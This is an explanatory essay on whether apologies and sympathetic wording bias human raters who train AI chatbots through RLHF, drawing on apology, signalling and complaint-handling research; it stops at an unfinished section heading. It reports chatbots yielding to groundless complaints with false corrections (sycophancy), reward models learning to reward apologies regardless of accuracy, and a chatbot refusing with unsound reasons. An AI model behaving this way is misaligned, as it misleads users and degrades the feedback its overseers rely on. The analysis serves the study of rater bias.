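# How apologies and sympathy affect human raters of AI answers

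## How human ratings train AI models, and where apologies come in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. These people, called raters, annotators or labellers, are usually paid to score answers or compare them. Developers adopted the method because nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones for everything people ask, but most people can pick the better of two answers. RLHF became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is now one stage of a longer training process.

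A rater who compares two answers sees their tone as well as their content. Some answers open with an apology or a line of sympathy, which may raise their ratings even when the rest of the content is no better. A model trained on these ratings could then learn to apologize or express sympathy whether or not its answers improve.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first take a language model that can only continue a text and train it to answer questions. They then have raters compare answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they have the chatbot produce many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more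 likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, so any pattern it has learned from their choices affects the chatbot's training, whether or not the developers intended it.

Human ratings enter training as preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, stress that such a label records a comparative judgment made under particular conditions and does not measure quality directly. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual criteria for raters, which are that an answer should be helpful, honest and harmless. These criteria leave a lot of room for disagreement. In the early projects that Lodoen and Orchard review, OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 76 percent of the time and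 Anthropic's 63 percent.

The form matters too. A common one, as Lambert explains, is a five-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Most developers then throw away the strength of the preference and keep only its direction, so a rater's faint lean counts for as much as a firm verdict. (Meta's developers did feed the strength into training for their Llama 2 model, but they dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.)

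An invented example shows how labels become scores. A user asks a chatbot for a 15 percent tip on a $240 restaurant bill. The chatbot replies "$32", and the user objects. One hundred raters then compare two possible replies to the objection. The plain version is "The figure I gave was wrong. A 15 percent tip on $240 is $36." The apologetic version adds "I'm so sorry" at the start. Sixty of the raters choose the apologetic version.

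The Bradley–Terry model is the formula that most reward models rest on. It gives each answer a score, $r$, and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A 60–40 split requires a gap of $\ln(0.60/0.40)$, or about 0.41. If the reward model gives the plain version 1.0, it must give the apologetic one about 1.41. Scores of 5.0 and 5.41 would give the same split, because the probability depends only on the difference.

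The reward model reaches that gap by trial and correction. For each label, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the two versions have equal scores, the penalty is 0.69 whichever one the rater chose. With a gap of 0.41, it falls to 0.51 for the 60 raters who chose the apologetic version and rises to 0.92 for the other 40, an average of about 0.67. No other gap gives a lower average for these labels, so training tends to settle there. The model now gives a higher score for three words of apology, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes that increase from one for getting the tip right.

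A 60–40 split would be a large effect for so little text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a smaller one, in which a move from a 50 to a 53 percent win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12. How much that matters depends on how far apart the answers already are. If a correct answer scores 2 points above a wrong one, it wins 88 percent of the time. If an apology adds 0.12 to the wrong answer's score, and we assume the effects simply add up, the correct answer still wins 87 percent of the time. An apology of that strength therefore seldom changes the outcome when one answer is much worse. It matters most when the answers are nearly equal, and the agreement rates above suggest that raters see many such pairs.

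### The parts of an apology

Scholars have drawn up many lists of the parts of an apology. In *Apologies and Law*, a review of research across legal fields, Robbennolt (2024) says a good apology names the wrong and the harm, admits fault and communicates regret. It may also promise better conduct and come with compensation. Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) use six components in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, and Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) identify twelve in *AI Apology*, a review of apologies by machines. The philosopher Nick Smith also lists twelve, but raters can't check several of them, such as sincere intentions and appropriate emotions, from text alone.

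Five parts of an apology are enough for short written answers, and the tip example can include all of them. "I'm so sorry" expresses regret, and "I got the sum wrong" accepts responsibility. "I used the wrong percentage" explains the mistake, "I'll check my arithmetic from now on" makes a promise, and "The tip is $36" provides the remedy.

Most of these lists count the remedy, or the offer of one, as part of the apology. For judging AI answers, it is better to separate the two, because the remedy is the work the rater has to assess. Here, "apology" means words expressing regret for a failure, with or without an admission, explanation or promise. "Remedy" means whatever repairs the failure, such as a refund or a corrected figure.

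The parts of an apology differ in how much information they give the user. The user learns from an admission that the earlier figure is unsafe to use, and an explanation may help them spot the same mistake elsewhere. A promise may be useful, but a chatbot that retains nothing from the conversation can't keep one. Regret alone gives the user the least information, which makes it the cleanest part to test.

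People respond differently to different parts of an apology. Lewicki and colleagues showed subjects a scenario of broken trust, with the components of an apology presented singly and in combination, and found that apologies with more components were more effective. *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the most important component was acknowledging responsibility. However, those subjects were judging the apology, while a rater is supposed to judge the answer.

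In English, "I'm sorry" can express regret for one's own failure or sorrow at someone else's trouble. It can also be a way to avoid the issue, as in Robbennolt's example "I'm sorry that you are having a problem." Harland and colleagues found that writers on apology often treat regret and the word "sorry" as the same thing, and they themselves could not offer a precise definition of regret after a long search of the literature. A count of "sorry" in chatbot answers therefore mixes several meanings.

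### Whose sympathy, and for whom

Expressed sympathy is wording in an answer that acknowledges the user's trouble or feelings. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, quote a case from October 2024 in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. The reply included "I understand how frustrating it can be". Magnus and colleagues argue that no feeling lies behind such words and that a chatbot is not the kind of agent that can apologize at all. They may be right, but the effect on ratings does not depend on it. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, an experiment on chatbot apologies, use a practical test that counts a chatbot's words as an apology if they would be one when a person said them sincerely.

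Raters may feel sympathy for the user or for the AI system. If the user has a wrong bill or a bad week, a sympathetic rater may want them to get a kind reply. A rater may also feel for a system that apologizes and judge it less harshly, much as people soften towards a contrite waiter. *The power of apology in mediation*, a Daily Journal article on settling disputes, mentions a theory that an apology encourages forgiveness by eliciting sympathy for the person apologizing.

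The two kinds of sympathy can push ratings in opposite directions. If the chatbot gets the tip wrong a second time and apologizes again, sympathy for the system would make a rater more lenient about the error, but sympathy for the user, who has now had two wrong figures, could well make the rater harsher. The wording can also affect ratings without stirring any feeling, since a rater might favour "I'm so sorry" simply because polite replies look professional.

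Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest one way raters' feelings could affect their ratings. They draw on psychological work which holds that people treat their emotional reaction to something as a clue to its quality. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no measurements of raters.

### Where raters meet this wording

Chatbots produce apologies in several situations, and what the rater has to judge differs in each.

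Apologies are most familiar in refusals. An answer might read, "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get into someone else's email account. If the account is yours, start with the provider's recovery page." The rater has to decide whether the refusal was right and whether the alternative is useful. Magnus and colleagues describe a real exchange in which a chatbot running Meta's Llama model declined to supply links to its sources, gave unsound reasons, and twice apologized "for any inconvenience". When the user pressed, it replied that it should not have offered those reasons.

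The tip example is a correction after a complaint, where an apology is appropriate only if the complaint is justified. Magnus and colleagues note that chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user expresses a grievance, whether or not it has any grounds. If the first answer had been the correct $36, then "I'm so sorry, you're right, it's $32" would be a worse answer than politely standing by $36. A rater who rewarded the $32 answer would be rewarding sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected.

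AI systems that carry out work over many steps sometimes report that a task failed. Such a report might read, "I'm sorry, I couldn't finish the conversion. Eleven of the twelve files are done; the twelfth is damaged, and I left it as it was." The report's value depends on whether it is accurate and complete. A rater who cannot easily inspect the files has to rely mostly on the report itself, and might mistake an apologetic tone for honesty.

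In replies to a distressed user, "sorry" usually expresses sympathy without admitting a failure: "I'm sorry, that sounds like a miserable week. If you can manage only one thing today, ring the landlord and ask for more time." Lambert illustrates the appeal of such replies with two answers to someone panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one warm. The answers differ in content as well as tone. Only the warm one advises the user to choose the one or two points the audience most needs to remember, so a rater could prefer it for that advice alone.

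### When an effect on ratings is a bias

An effect on ratings counts as a bias when the rating changes although nothing the rater was asked to judge has changed, so whether a preference for apologies is a bias depends on the instructions. If raters of the two tip answers are asked to judge only whether the correction is accurate and complete, any consistent preference for the apologetic version is a bias. If they are also asked to judge courtesy, some preference for it is consistent with their instructions. The case for counting warmth is stronger with the distressed user, because the harmlessness criterion that Lodoen and Orchard describe includes taking care with sensitive topics. Even when warmth counts, ratings can still be biased if raters score accuracy and tone separately and an apology raises the accuracy score.

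The test requires a matched pair, meaning two answers that differ only in the feature under study. Both tip answers say that the earlier figure was wrong. If only the apologetic one said so, a rater could sensibly prefer it for the warning, and the comparison would show nothing about regret. Ashktorab and colleagues likewise varied the apology and held the correction constant. However, every version in their experiment contained some apology, so the results can be used to rank kinds of apology but not to measure what an apology adds to a plain correction.

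Bias also differs from noise. If some raters like an apology and as many others find it grating, their choices cancel out over enough labels, but a lean that many raters share remains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express its effect as the fraction of labels affected times the size of the shift in them. If a fifth of the labels come from raters who choose the apologetic version 65 percent of the time, and the rest split evenly, the apologetic version is chosen 53 percent of the time overall. Collecting ten times as many labels would make that figure more precise but would not bring it back to 50. Their concern is raters under strain, but the calculation applies to any shared lean.

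There is reason to suspect that apologies in particular influence raters. Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has a disproportionate influence on the rater's choice, and apologies nearly always come at the beginning. However, his rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from AI models have little noise but more bias. That is one reason developers still pay a dollar or more for a human judgment when an AI model can supply one for under a cent. A sizeable apology effect would be evidence against the rule.

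The rating scale can also make the result harder to interpret. If the scale doesn't allow ties, a rater who finds the two tip answers equally good must still choose one, and "I'm so sorry" is the only difference left to base the choice on. A preference for the apologetic version would then show that the apology breaks ties, which is a weaker finding than that raters mistake it for quality. Letting raters choose a tie, and counting how many do, would help distinguish these two explanations.

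## Three views of what an apology does to a judgment

If raters could call the two tip replies a tie, would they still favour the one that opens with "I'm so sorry"? Research on apologies between people supports three answers. The first is that they would, because an apology makes a reply seem better than its arithmetic warrants. The second is that they would hardly notice the apology, because people discount words that take no effort. The third is that they would favour that reply and be right to, because considerate treatment is part of good service.

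Nobody has proposed any of these three views as a theory of AI raters. Each combines findings on blame, trust or complaint handling from research that mostly addressed other questions. Only the argument about words that a speaker gives up nothing to say has a worked-out model.

### Credit the work has not earned

An apology can change how people feel about whoever made the mistake, and that feeling may affect how they rate the work. *Apologies, Remorse, and Amends* (Robbennolt, 2024) collects experiments in which apologies reduced anger, lowered the responsibility that people assigned to the offender, and made a repeat of the offence seem less likely. A rater who reacted the same way to a chatbot's apology for a wrong figure might treat the error as a one-off and check the second figure less carefully.

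People may react to an apology almost automatically. Darby and Schlenker (1989), in *Children's reactions to transgressions*, had second and fifth graders judge wrongdoers with good and bad reputations. The older children thought that those with bad reputations apologized merely to avoid punishment. An apology still reduced the punishment and made the wrongdoer more likable, whatever else the children knew. Darby and Schlenker suggest that people learn a script in which an apology leads to forgiveness, and that they follow it even when they doubt the motive.

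An apology can also change a judgment by making the person judging feel sympathy. A summary of jury research in The Jury Expert reports that mock jurors felt less anger and more sympathy towards a defendant who apologized fully, and thought the defendant had a better moral character. Like most raters, those jurors were judging an injury to someone else. Hashimoto and Karasawa (2011), in *Victim and Observer Asymmetries in Their Reactions to an Apology*, likewise treat blame and empathy as the two paths from apology to forgiveness.

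Forgiving someone is different from overrating their work, but the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores given to others, would connect the two. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor. He was warm and respectful towards students in one interview and cold in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Most of those who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold one found it irritating. His mannerisms and accent also got better ratings when he was warm. To rule out that he had simply smiled more, Nisbett and Wilson played the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings barely differed between the two versions.

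The students seemed unaware of the effect. When Nisbett and Wilson asked, most said that their liking for the instructor had not influenced their other ratings, and some denied it heatedly. Those who saw the cold interview tended to believe the reverse, that his looks and accent had made them like him less.

The published statistics allow a rough estimate of effect size (d), the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The warm manner raised liking by about 1.6 standard deviations and ratings of appearance, mannerisms and accent by 0.7 to 0.9, roughly half as much. Three words of apology can't plausibly change liking as much as seven minutes of warmth. If half of a small change in liking carries over to other ratings, those ratings would change even less.

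Appearance and accent are also matters of taste, whereas a tip of $36 is either right or wrong. Two other studies are closer to a rater's job because they concern performance, although neither involves an answer that the judge could check against a fact. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay substantially higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, a study of first impressions, found that people rated a lecturer a more effective teacher when the researchers had told them that the lecturer was warm. If a halo affects ratings of AI answers, the effect should be strongest where answers are hard to check, such as the report on a file conversion that the rater can't inspect.

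### Words that cost nothing

Economists start from what the recipient could learn from an apology. Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, models an apology as a signal about the apologizer's character. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, set out a simple version for a firm and its customer.

The firm is either good or bad. It knows which, but the customer can only estimate the probability that it is good. The result of the firm's work depends partly on its type and partly on luck, so good firms sometimes fail too. After a failure, the firm decides whether to apologize, and the customer revises the estimate based on the failure and whether the firm apologized. The customer then learns how likely the alternative is to be good, and stays only if the firm seems more likely to be good.

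The firm apologizes when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

$$\pi\,[F(b_1)-F(b_0)] > \kappa$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from keeping the customer, $\kappa$ is the cost of the apology, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ are the customer's beliefs with and without an apology. $F(b)$ is the probability that a customer with belief $b$ stays.

Suppose a plumber's repair leaks, and apologizing means redoing the job free, at a cost of $40 to the plumber. Keeping the customer is worth $100 to a good plumber but only $30 to a bad one, whose next leak will drive the customer away. Suppose also that customers assume good plumbers make this offer and bad ones don't. A good plumber then gains $60 by making the offer, while a bad one would lose $10, so only good plumbers make it and the customers are right. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If the apology costs nothing, both kinds of plumber gain by making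 it, so customers learn nothing from it.

Both plumbers face the same $40 bill, but a good plumber has more to gain from the offer, so customers can use it to tell the two apart. Halperin and colleagues write that an apology can also distinguish good firms from bad ones if apologizing costs good firms less, or if good and bad firms fail in different situations.

Real plumbers sort themselves less neatly, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, handles the untidy case. Suppose the customer starts out 60 percent sure that the plumber is good. Good plumbers botch 10 percent of jobs and bad ones 40 percent, so the leak cuts the customer's belief to 27 percent. If 80 percent of good plumbers and 20 percent of bad ones then offer a free repair, the odds that this one is good, given the offer, are

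$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.1}{0.4}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\frac{3}{2}$$

That is a probability of 60 percent, so the offer returns the belief to exactly where it started. If 95 percent of both good and bad plumbers say "I'm so sorry", the last fraction becomes 1 and the belief stays at 27 percent.

The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose 70 percent of its second attempts at a sum are correct, and it apologizes in 95 percent of its replies to complaints whether or not the new figure is right. A rater who sees the apology should still be 70 percent sure of the figure. If the chatbot apologized in 90 percent of its correct replies but only 60 percent of its wrong ones, the apology should raise the rater's confidence to 78 percent. An apology that takes no effort can therefore carry information if it appears more often with correct answers. By Ho's reasoning, this link is unlikely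 to last, because poor performers will copy whatever is rewarded. With a chatbot, this would happen in training if a reward model scored apologies highly on both right and wrong answers.

An apology also changes a person's judgment little when they are already sure. The free repair in the plumber example raises a belief from 27 percent to 60 percent, but it would raise a belief of 97 percent only to 99 percent. A rater who has worked out 15 percent of $240 doesn't need to judge the chatbot's answer by its manner.

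Besides costing money, an apology can hurt a firm in two other ways, according to a VoxEU column by the economists behind the 2019 paper. A promise exposes the firm to a harsher judgment if it fails again, and the apology can harm the firm's reputation. A rater who compares two replies never sees whether the chatbot kept its promise. Reputation is more relevant, because the closest a chatbot comes to a loss is a lower rating. "I got the sum wrong" risks a lower rating if the rater would otherwise have missed the mistake, whereas "I'm so sorry" reveals very little. Ho's reasoning therefore gives raters more reason to take notice of an admission than of regret.

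Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, reach a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Their model contrasts someone who wrongs a partner by accident and wants to keep the relationship with someone who means to exploit the partner again. A costly apology tells them apart when

$$b_e < a < b_c\,\frac{w}{1-w}$$

where $a$ is the cost of the apology, $b_e$ the gain from one exploitation, $b_c$ the gain from one round of cooperation, and $w$ the probability of another round. If exploitation brings 10, cooperation brings 5 and $w$ is 0.8, any cost between 10 and 20 will do. The exploiter won't pay it, and the honest partner will.

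They then tested whether people respond to the cost itself or only to being compensated. In one experiment, participants learned that a partner (who was fictitious) had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and then apologized. In some cases the partner had paid a fee to send the apology, and none of that fee went to the participant. Participants judged the paid apology more sincere and held back from sending a complaint.

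Apologizing without giving anything up can even do harm. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) cite an economic game in which an apology sent with an unfair offer provoked retaliation. In Halperin and colleagues' Uber experiment, an apology without a coupon did little to increase later spending.

### Consideration as part of the service

Research on complaint handling treats the manner of a reply as part of its quality, whereas both arguments so far treat the two as separate. Gelbrich and Roschk (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses*, describe how customers look for fairness in what they receive, in the procedure, and in how the company treats them. The last, called interactional justice, includes politeness and respect. A customer who gets a full refund from a rude clerk has received worse service than one who gets the same refund from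 a polite clerk, so it is not a mistake to give the rude clerk a lower score.

Gelbrich and Roschk class an apology as compensation, alongside refunds and replacements, because a failure can make customers lose face or self-esteem as well as money. An expression of regret restores some of their face or self-esteem, so the argument is strongest when they have lost either. If a chatbot miscalculates a tip, the user has probably lost no face unless they had already told others the amount.

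Apologies can also provide information. Robbennolt notes that an apology that spells out the wrong helps establish a shared record of what happened, and that people who bring injury claims often want such a record. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Robbennolt's surveys of more than 550 people about a hypothetical injury case found that apologies accepting fault had more impact than sympathy alone. People may have been responding to the information in the admission, but a fuller apology might also arouse more sympathy, so the result also fits the unearned-credit argument.

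The case for a higher rating is weakest when the apology is a stock phrase. Ashktorab and colleagues call apologies "rote" when a script produces them automatically, such as the recorded message to callers on hold. They grant that rote apologies have some value as politeness but say they may be insulting after significant harm. An explanation such as "I used the wrong percentage", if true, justifies a higher rating better than "I'm so sorry" does.

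None of these researchers argues that AI raters should reward apologies, and whether they should depends on the raters' instructions. The complaint research also has a problem. Gelbrich and Roschk report that customers' ratings of the three kinds of fairness are often highly correlated, and they suggest halo effects as one possible reason. Customers' ratings of how well they were treated may therefore partly reflect whether they got their money back.

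### Where the views part

Experiments disagree about whether words alone can change a judgment. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) observe that anonymous strangers who have broken someone's trust often win it back with cheap promises and apologies. Ohtsubo and Watanabe compare three studies that used repeated economic games. One found little benefit from a free apology, and another found a small one. The third, by Ho, found a positive effect that did not differ significantly with the cost of the apology. These results count against the prediction that people ignore free words, but they don't refute Ho's account of what such words prove. If raters respond to free words anyway, that account explains why the credit is unearned.

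Unlike most of these subjects, raters have not been wronged. Risen and Gilovich (2007), in *Target and Observer Differences in the Acceptance of Questionable Apologies*, hypothesized that observers distinguish spontaneous apologies from coerced ones, while the people receiving them do not. If so, raters might be harder to win over than users. The judge's role can also matter. Robbennolt reports that injured people lower their settlement demands somewhat after an apology, whereas lawyers assessing an apology to a client raise theirs, perhaps because they read it as an admission. A rater whose task is to find errors could react more like the lawyer.

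The three accounts also differ in what they require of a machine. An apology can win undeserved credit as long as raters react to its wording as they would to a person's. Ashktorab and colleagues cite the philosopher Mallory's proposal that users treat a chatbot's output as testimony in a kind of make-believe, and suggest that something similar may hold for its apologies. Ho's model requires the apologizer to have something at stake. The argument from service applies to a chatbot's warning that an earlier figure was wrong, which is useful whatever its source, but it is less clear that a chatbot can show anyone respect.

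The practical disagreement is over whether developers could remove the effect without losing something of value. If they deleted "I'm so sorry" from the tip reply, the user would lose little except perhaps some courtesy, but deleting "The figure I gave was wrong" would remove the warning. For the user having a miserable week, the sympathetic sentence may be much of the help.

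## Apologies to customers: satisfaction, spending and repeat business

Marketing researchers have studied how firms answer complaints since the early 1980s. Some studies record how satisfied customers say they are, and others record whether customers come back and how much they spend. Apologies seem to improve satisfaction more than spending. This difference may help show whether people give apologies more credit than they deserve or discount them because they are easy to make.

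### From the firm's reply to the customer's loyalty

Suppose a shop delivers a washing machine two weeks late and the buyer complains. Fairness theory, also called justice theory, holds that the buyer's satisfaction depends on how fair the buyer finds the outcome, the procedure and the treatment. The outcome is what the shop offers, such as a refund of the delivery charge. The procedure is how the shop deals with the complaint, including whether it takes one phone call or six. The treatment is how the staff behave on the phone.

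Gelbrich and Roschk tested this idea in a 2011 meta-analysis of 87 studies with 28,826 participants. In their model, the firm's reply affects the three judgments of fairness, fairness affects satisfaction, and satisfaction affects whether customers intend to return and to recommend the firm. They sort replies into compensation, considerate behaviour by staff, and good procedures. They also distinguish satisfaction with how one complaint was handled from satisfaction with the firm overall.

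A path coefficient measures the strength of each link. A coefficient of 0.5 means that when the cause rises by one standard deviation, the outcome rises by half a standard deviation, with the other causes held constant. The first three rows below show how each kind of reply affects each judgment of fairness, and the last two show how each judgment affects satisfaction.

| | Fairness of outcome | Fairness of treatment | Fairness of procedure |
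|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of compensation | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Effect of considerate staff | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Effect of good procedures | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Effect on satisfaction with the complaint's handling | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Effect on satisfaction with the firm overall | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Customers' satisfaction with the handling of a complaint depends mainly on the outcome, meaning what they got. In Gelbrich and Roschk's meta-analysis, the effects of treatment (0.12) and procedure (0.11) are not statistically significant, partly because they ran their model as if it had 241 participants, the size of a typical sample. The earlier meta-analysis they compare it with used 3,214 and found effects of 0.45 for outcome, 0.25 for treatment and 0.09 for procedure, all of them significant.

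Customers' overall satisfaction with a firm depends at least as much on how the firm treats them as on the outcome of their complaint. Overall satisfaction also has a stronger effect on loyalty (0.56) than satisfaction with the complaint's handling does (0.30), so if the model is right, polite treatment should help to bring customers back. However, "loyalty" in these studies usually means that customers said they intended to return.

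### Where apologies sit in these figures

None of these coefficients separates the effect of an apology from other effects. Gelbrich and Roschk class apologies as compensation, so their 0.53 averages over apologies, refunds and replacements. Their description of considerate staff also includes showing regret for any inconvenience, so some of the effect of saying sorry may be in that row instead.

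Politeness doesn't make a refund any larger, yet customers who dealt with polite staff judged the outcome fairer. The correlation was 0.22 across seven samples with 1,863 participants, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.45 for two groups of equal size. In most of the studies the researchers set the firm's reply themselves, so it is unlikely that polite staff were simply offering more compensation.

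Multiplying the coefficients along each path, and adding up the results, shows how considerate staff affect satisfaction with the complaint's handling:

$$0.22\times0.54+0.59\times0.12+0.14\times0.11\approx0.20$$

The first product, about 0.12, is the estimated benefit of considerate staff that comes from making the outcome seem fairer. It accounts for more than half of their total benefit. That looks like the halo effect, which would support the unearned-credit view. But customers may also have good reason to see the outcome as fairer, because considerate staff also explain why the failure occurred. A buyer who learns that a strike delayed the washing machine might reasonably accept a smaller refund.

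Compensation also raised the perceived fairness of treatment by 0.45, a stronger effect than the reverse. Gelbrich and Roschk suggest that customers may see a refund as a friendly act, which would help explain why ratings of the three kinds of fairness correlate at about 0.6.

Treatment also had a larger effect on satisfaction with the complaint's handling in surveys (0.20) than in experiments (zero). Customers answering a survey recall the refund and the clerk together, so their impression of one can easily affect their impression of the other, whereas an experimenter can vary the two separately. The surveys may therefore overstate the effect of treatment, although the experiments also used more students, who might react differently.

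The kind of loss also matters. Fair treatment had an effect of 0.25 on satisfaction with complaint handling when no money was involved and zero when money was at stake, though this comparison is based on only six and seven samples. In *Identifying Appropriate Compensation Types for Service Failures*, Gelbrich and Roschk (2014) reached a similar result from a further meta-analysis and an experiment. Compensation generally worked best when it gave back what the customer had lost: money for a financial loss, a new product for a faulty one, and psychological compensation, such as an apology, for a lack of attention. By that rule, the best compensation for a wrong tip figure is the correct figure.

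Roschk and Kaiser (2012), in *The nature of an apology*, objected that earlier work treated an apology as simply present or absent. Their experiments examined its empathy, intensity and timing. Customers were more satisfied when the apology was more empathetic and more intense, and less satisfied when it came late. Empathy mattered most. The difference in satisfaction came from how well the firm delivered the apology, not from its mere presence. A bare "I'm so sorry" may therefore satisfy customers less than a sentence that shows some understanding of their trouble.

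When the failure lay in how the firm provided the service, an apology had an overall effect comparable to that of compensation, which Roschk and Kaiser put at 1.02. They caution that this figure averages over all kinds of failure, and that compensation probably has a larger effect when the firm has failed to deliver the service itself. A wrong answer from a chatbot is closer to a failure to deliver. Wirtz and Mattila (2004), in *Consumer responses to compensation, speed of recovery and apology*, found that these three responses act jointly, so the value of an apology may also depend on what comes with it.

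### Happier after a failure than before it

Marketing researchers use the term "service recovery paradox" for cases where a customer ends up more satisfied after a well-handled failure than if nothing had gone wrong. For example, a hotel guest whose room isn't ready might leave happier than if it had been, because the manager apologized and moved her to a suite. If this were common, firms would have little to fear from failures they repaired well.

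*Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) pooled studies that compared customers after a strong recovery from a service failure with customers who had suffered no failure, or with the same customers before the failure. Satisfaction was higher after the recovery (a correlation of 0.125, or an effect size of about 0.25). Intention to buy again was slightly lower (−0.07), as were recommendations and the firm's image (both −0.08), but none of these three differences was statistically significant. The results for recommendations and image come from only six and two samples, respectively.

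Even the gain in satisfaction depends heavily on the setting. The correlation was 0.50 in the four samples from hotels, 0.04 in restaurants and −0.06 elsewhere. De Matos and colleagues left out a study of about 48,000 customers because it would have outweighed all the others.

The meta-analysis compared customers who had a failure and then a recovery with customers who had no failure. The recovered customers were more satisfied, but the difference in intention to return was near zero. They were about as willing to return as the others, which is a good result for a firm that has just let them down. The meta-analysis tested each recovery as a whole, so it can't show what the apology contributed.

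In a newer meta-analysis, *Customers' emotions in service failure and recovery*, Valentini, Orsingher and Polyakova (2020) pooled 89 samples to test which responses weaken the link between customers' negative emotions and their later judgments of the firm. Money weakened the link, though it left customers "less angry but not happier". A replacement without money did not weaken it. Apologies were among the most common responses in the studies, but this meta-analysis, like the earlier one, did not test them separately.

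### Late rides and a five-dollar coupon

Field experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the words. Halperin and colleagues, three of whom worked for the ride-hailing company Uber at the time, ran the largest one in 2017. It covered 1.5 million riders in six of Uber's biggest markets. Riders entered the experiment after a trip that overran the app's estimate, usually by 10 to 15 minutes, and was among the 5 percent most delayed in that city. Uber sent its email an hour after the trip, and the researchers tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

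Half of the eight groups received a $5 coupon for a future trip. In each half, one group got no apology and the other three each got a different one. The basic message expressed regret ("we hate that your latest trip fell short"). A second accepted the blame ("that's our fault"), and a third promised that Uber was working hard on reliable arrival times. None of the three, as printed in the paper, contains the word "sorry". The researchers left out an apology built on empathy because they thought it too difficult for a corporation to convey by email, so the experiment can't test the element that mattered most in Roschk and Kaiser's study.

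Average spending over the next seven days, after subtracting the value of any coupons, barely differed between the groups:

| What the rider received | Spending | Trips | Took another trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $45.42 | 2.85 | 67.4% |
| Coupon only | $45.74 | 2.88 | 68.0% |
| Apology only | $45.75 | 2.85 | 67.2% |
| Apology and coupon | $45.65 | 2.88 | 67.9% |

After adjusting for differences between riders, Halperin and colleagues found that the coupon alone raised spending by 1.5 percent. The coupon with the basic apology raised it by the same amount, so the apology added nothing to the coupon's effect. The basic apology alone raised spending by 0.7 percent, which is within the margin of error. They adjusted the results because a technical limit on how Uber could assign new customers had left the groups slightly unequal. Without the adjustment, the apology appears to raise spending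 as much as the coupon.

The apologies did worse as time passed. By day 84, riders who had received only the basic apology were spending 0.9 percent less than those who had received nothing, and those who had received only the promise were spending 1.4 percent less. Neither figure is reliable alone, but the combined effect of the three apologies without a coupon was significantly negative. With a coupon, riders who had received the basic or blame-accepting apology were still spending about 1 percent more, while those who had received the promise were spending slightly less. Halperin and colleagues warn in the abstract of the version published in 2022 that an apology that promises to do better can be worse than none.

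Riders opened only about 30 percent of the emails. If unopened emails had no effect, the effect on riders who read theirs was roughly three times as large as the average across everyone emailed. For those readers, the seven-day result for the basic apology would then fit anything from a loss of about 2 percent to a gain of about 6 percent. The researchers estimate that a late trip reduces a rider's spending by 5 to 10 percent, so an apology that riders read could have recovered much of that loss for a week. The same correction at 84 days gives a range from a 6 percent loss to almost no gain, which makes a lasting benefit unlikely.

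Halperin and colleagues also tested repeated apologies. Some riders who had a second or third late trip received another apology, and others did not. The first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2 percent over seven days, and the second made no significant difference. The third reduced spending compared with riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies with coupons. Repeated apologies without a coupon had no significant effect.

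The researchers interpret this harm as the result of a broken promise. That fits their test, which drew its riders from the group whose message made an explicit promise, but it also makes it hard to say whether repeating mere regret would do the same harm. A chatbot that promises to check its arithmetic and then gets the next sum wrong is in much the same position as Uber was with those riders.

An apology also helped less after moderately late trips than after slightly or extremely late ones. Ho's signalling model predicts this pattern because riders can blame a slight delay on chance and an extreme one on the weather, which leaves them unsure about Uber.

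*Frustration-Based Promotions* (Cohen, Fiszer and Kim, 2021) describes a separate test that the ride-sharing company Via ran at about the same time. According to NYU Stern, the test covered several thousand riders in New York and Washington who had waited at least eight minutes longer than Via estimated. According to Halperin and colleagues' summary, a $5 credit after a bad ride raised spending, the same credit at a random time did not, and an apology without a credit had no significant effect. The other company's test gave much the same result for an apology alone.

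### Bad ratings on eBay

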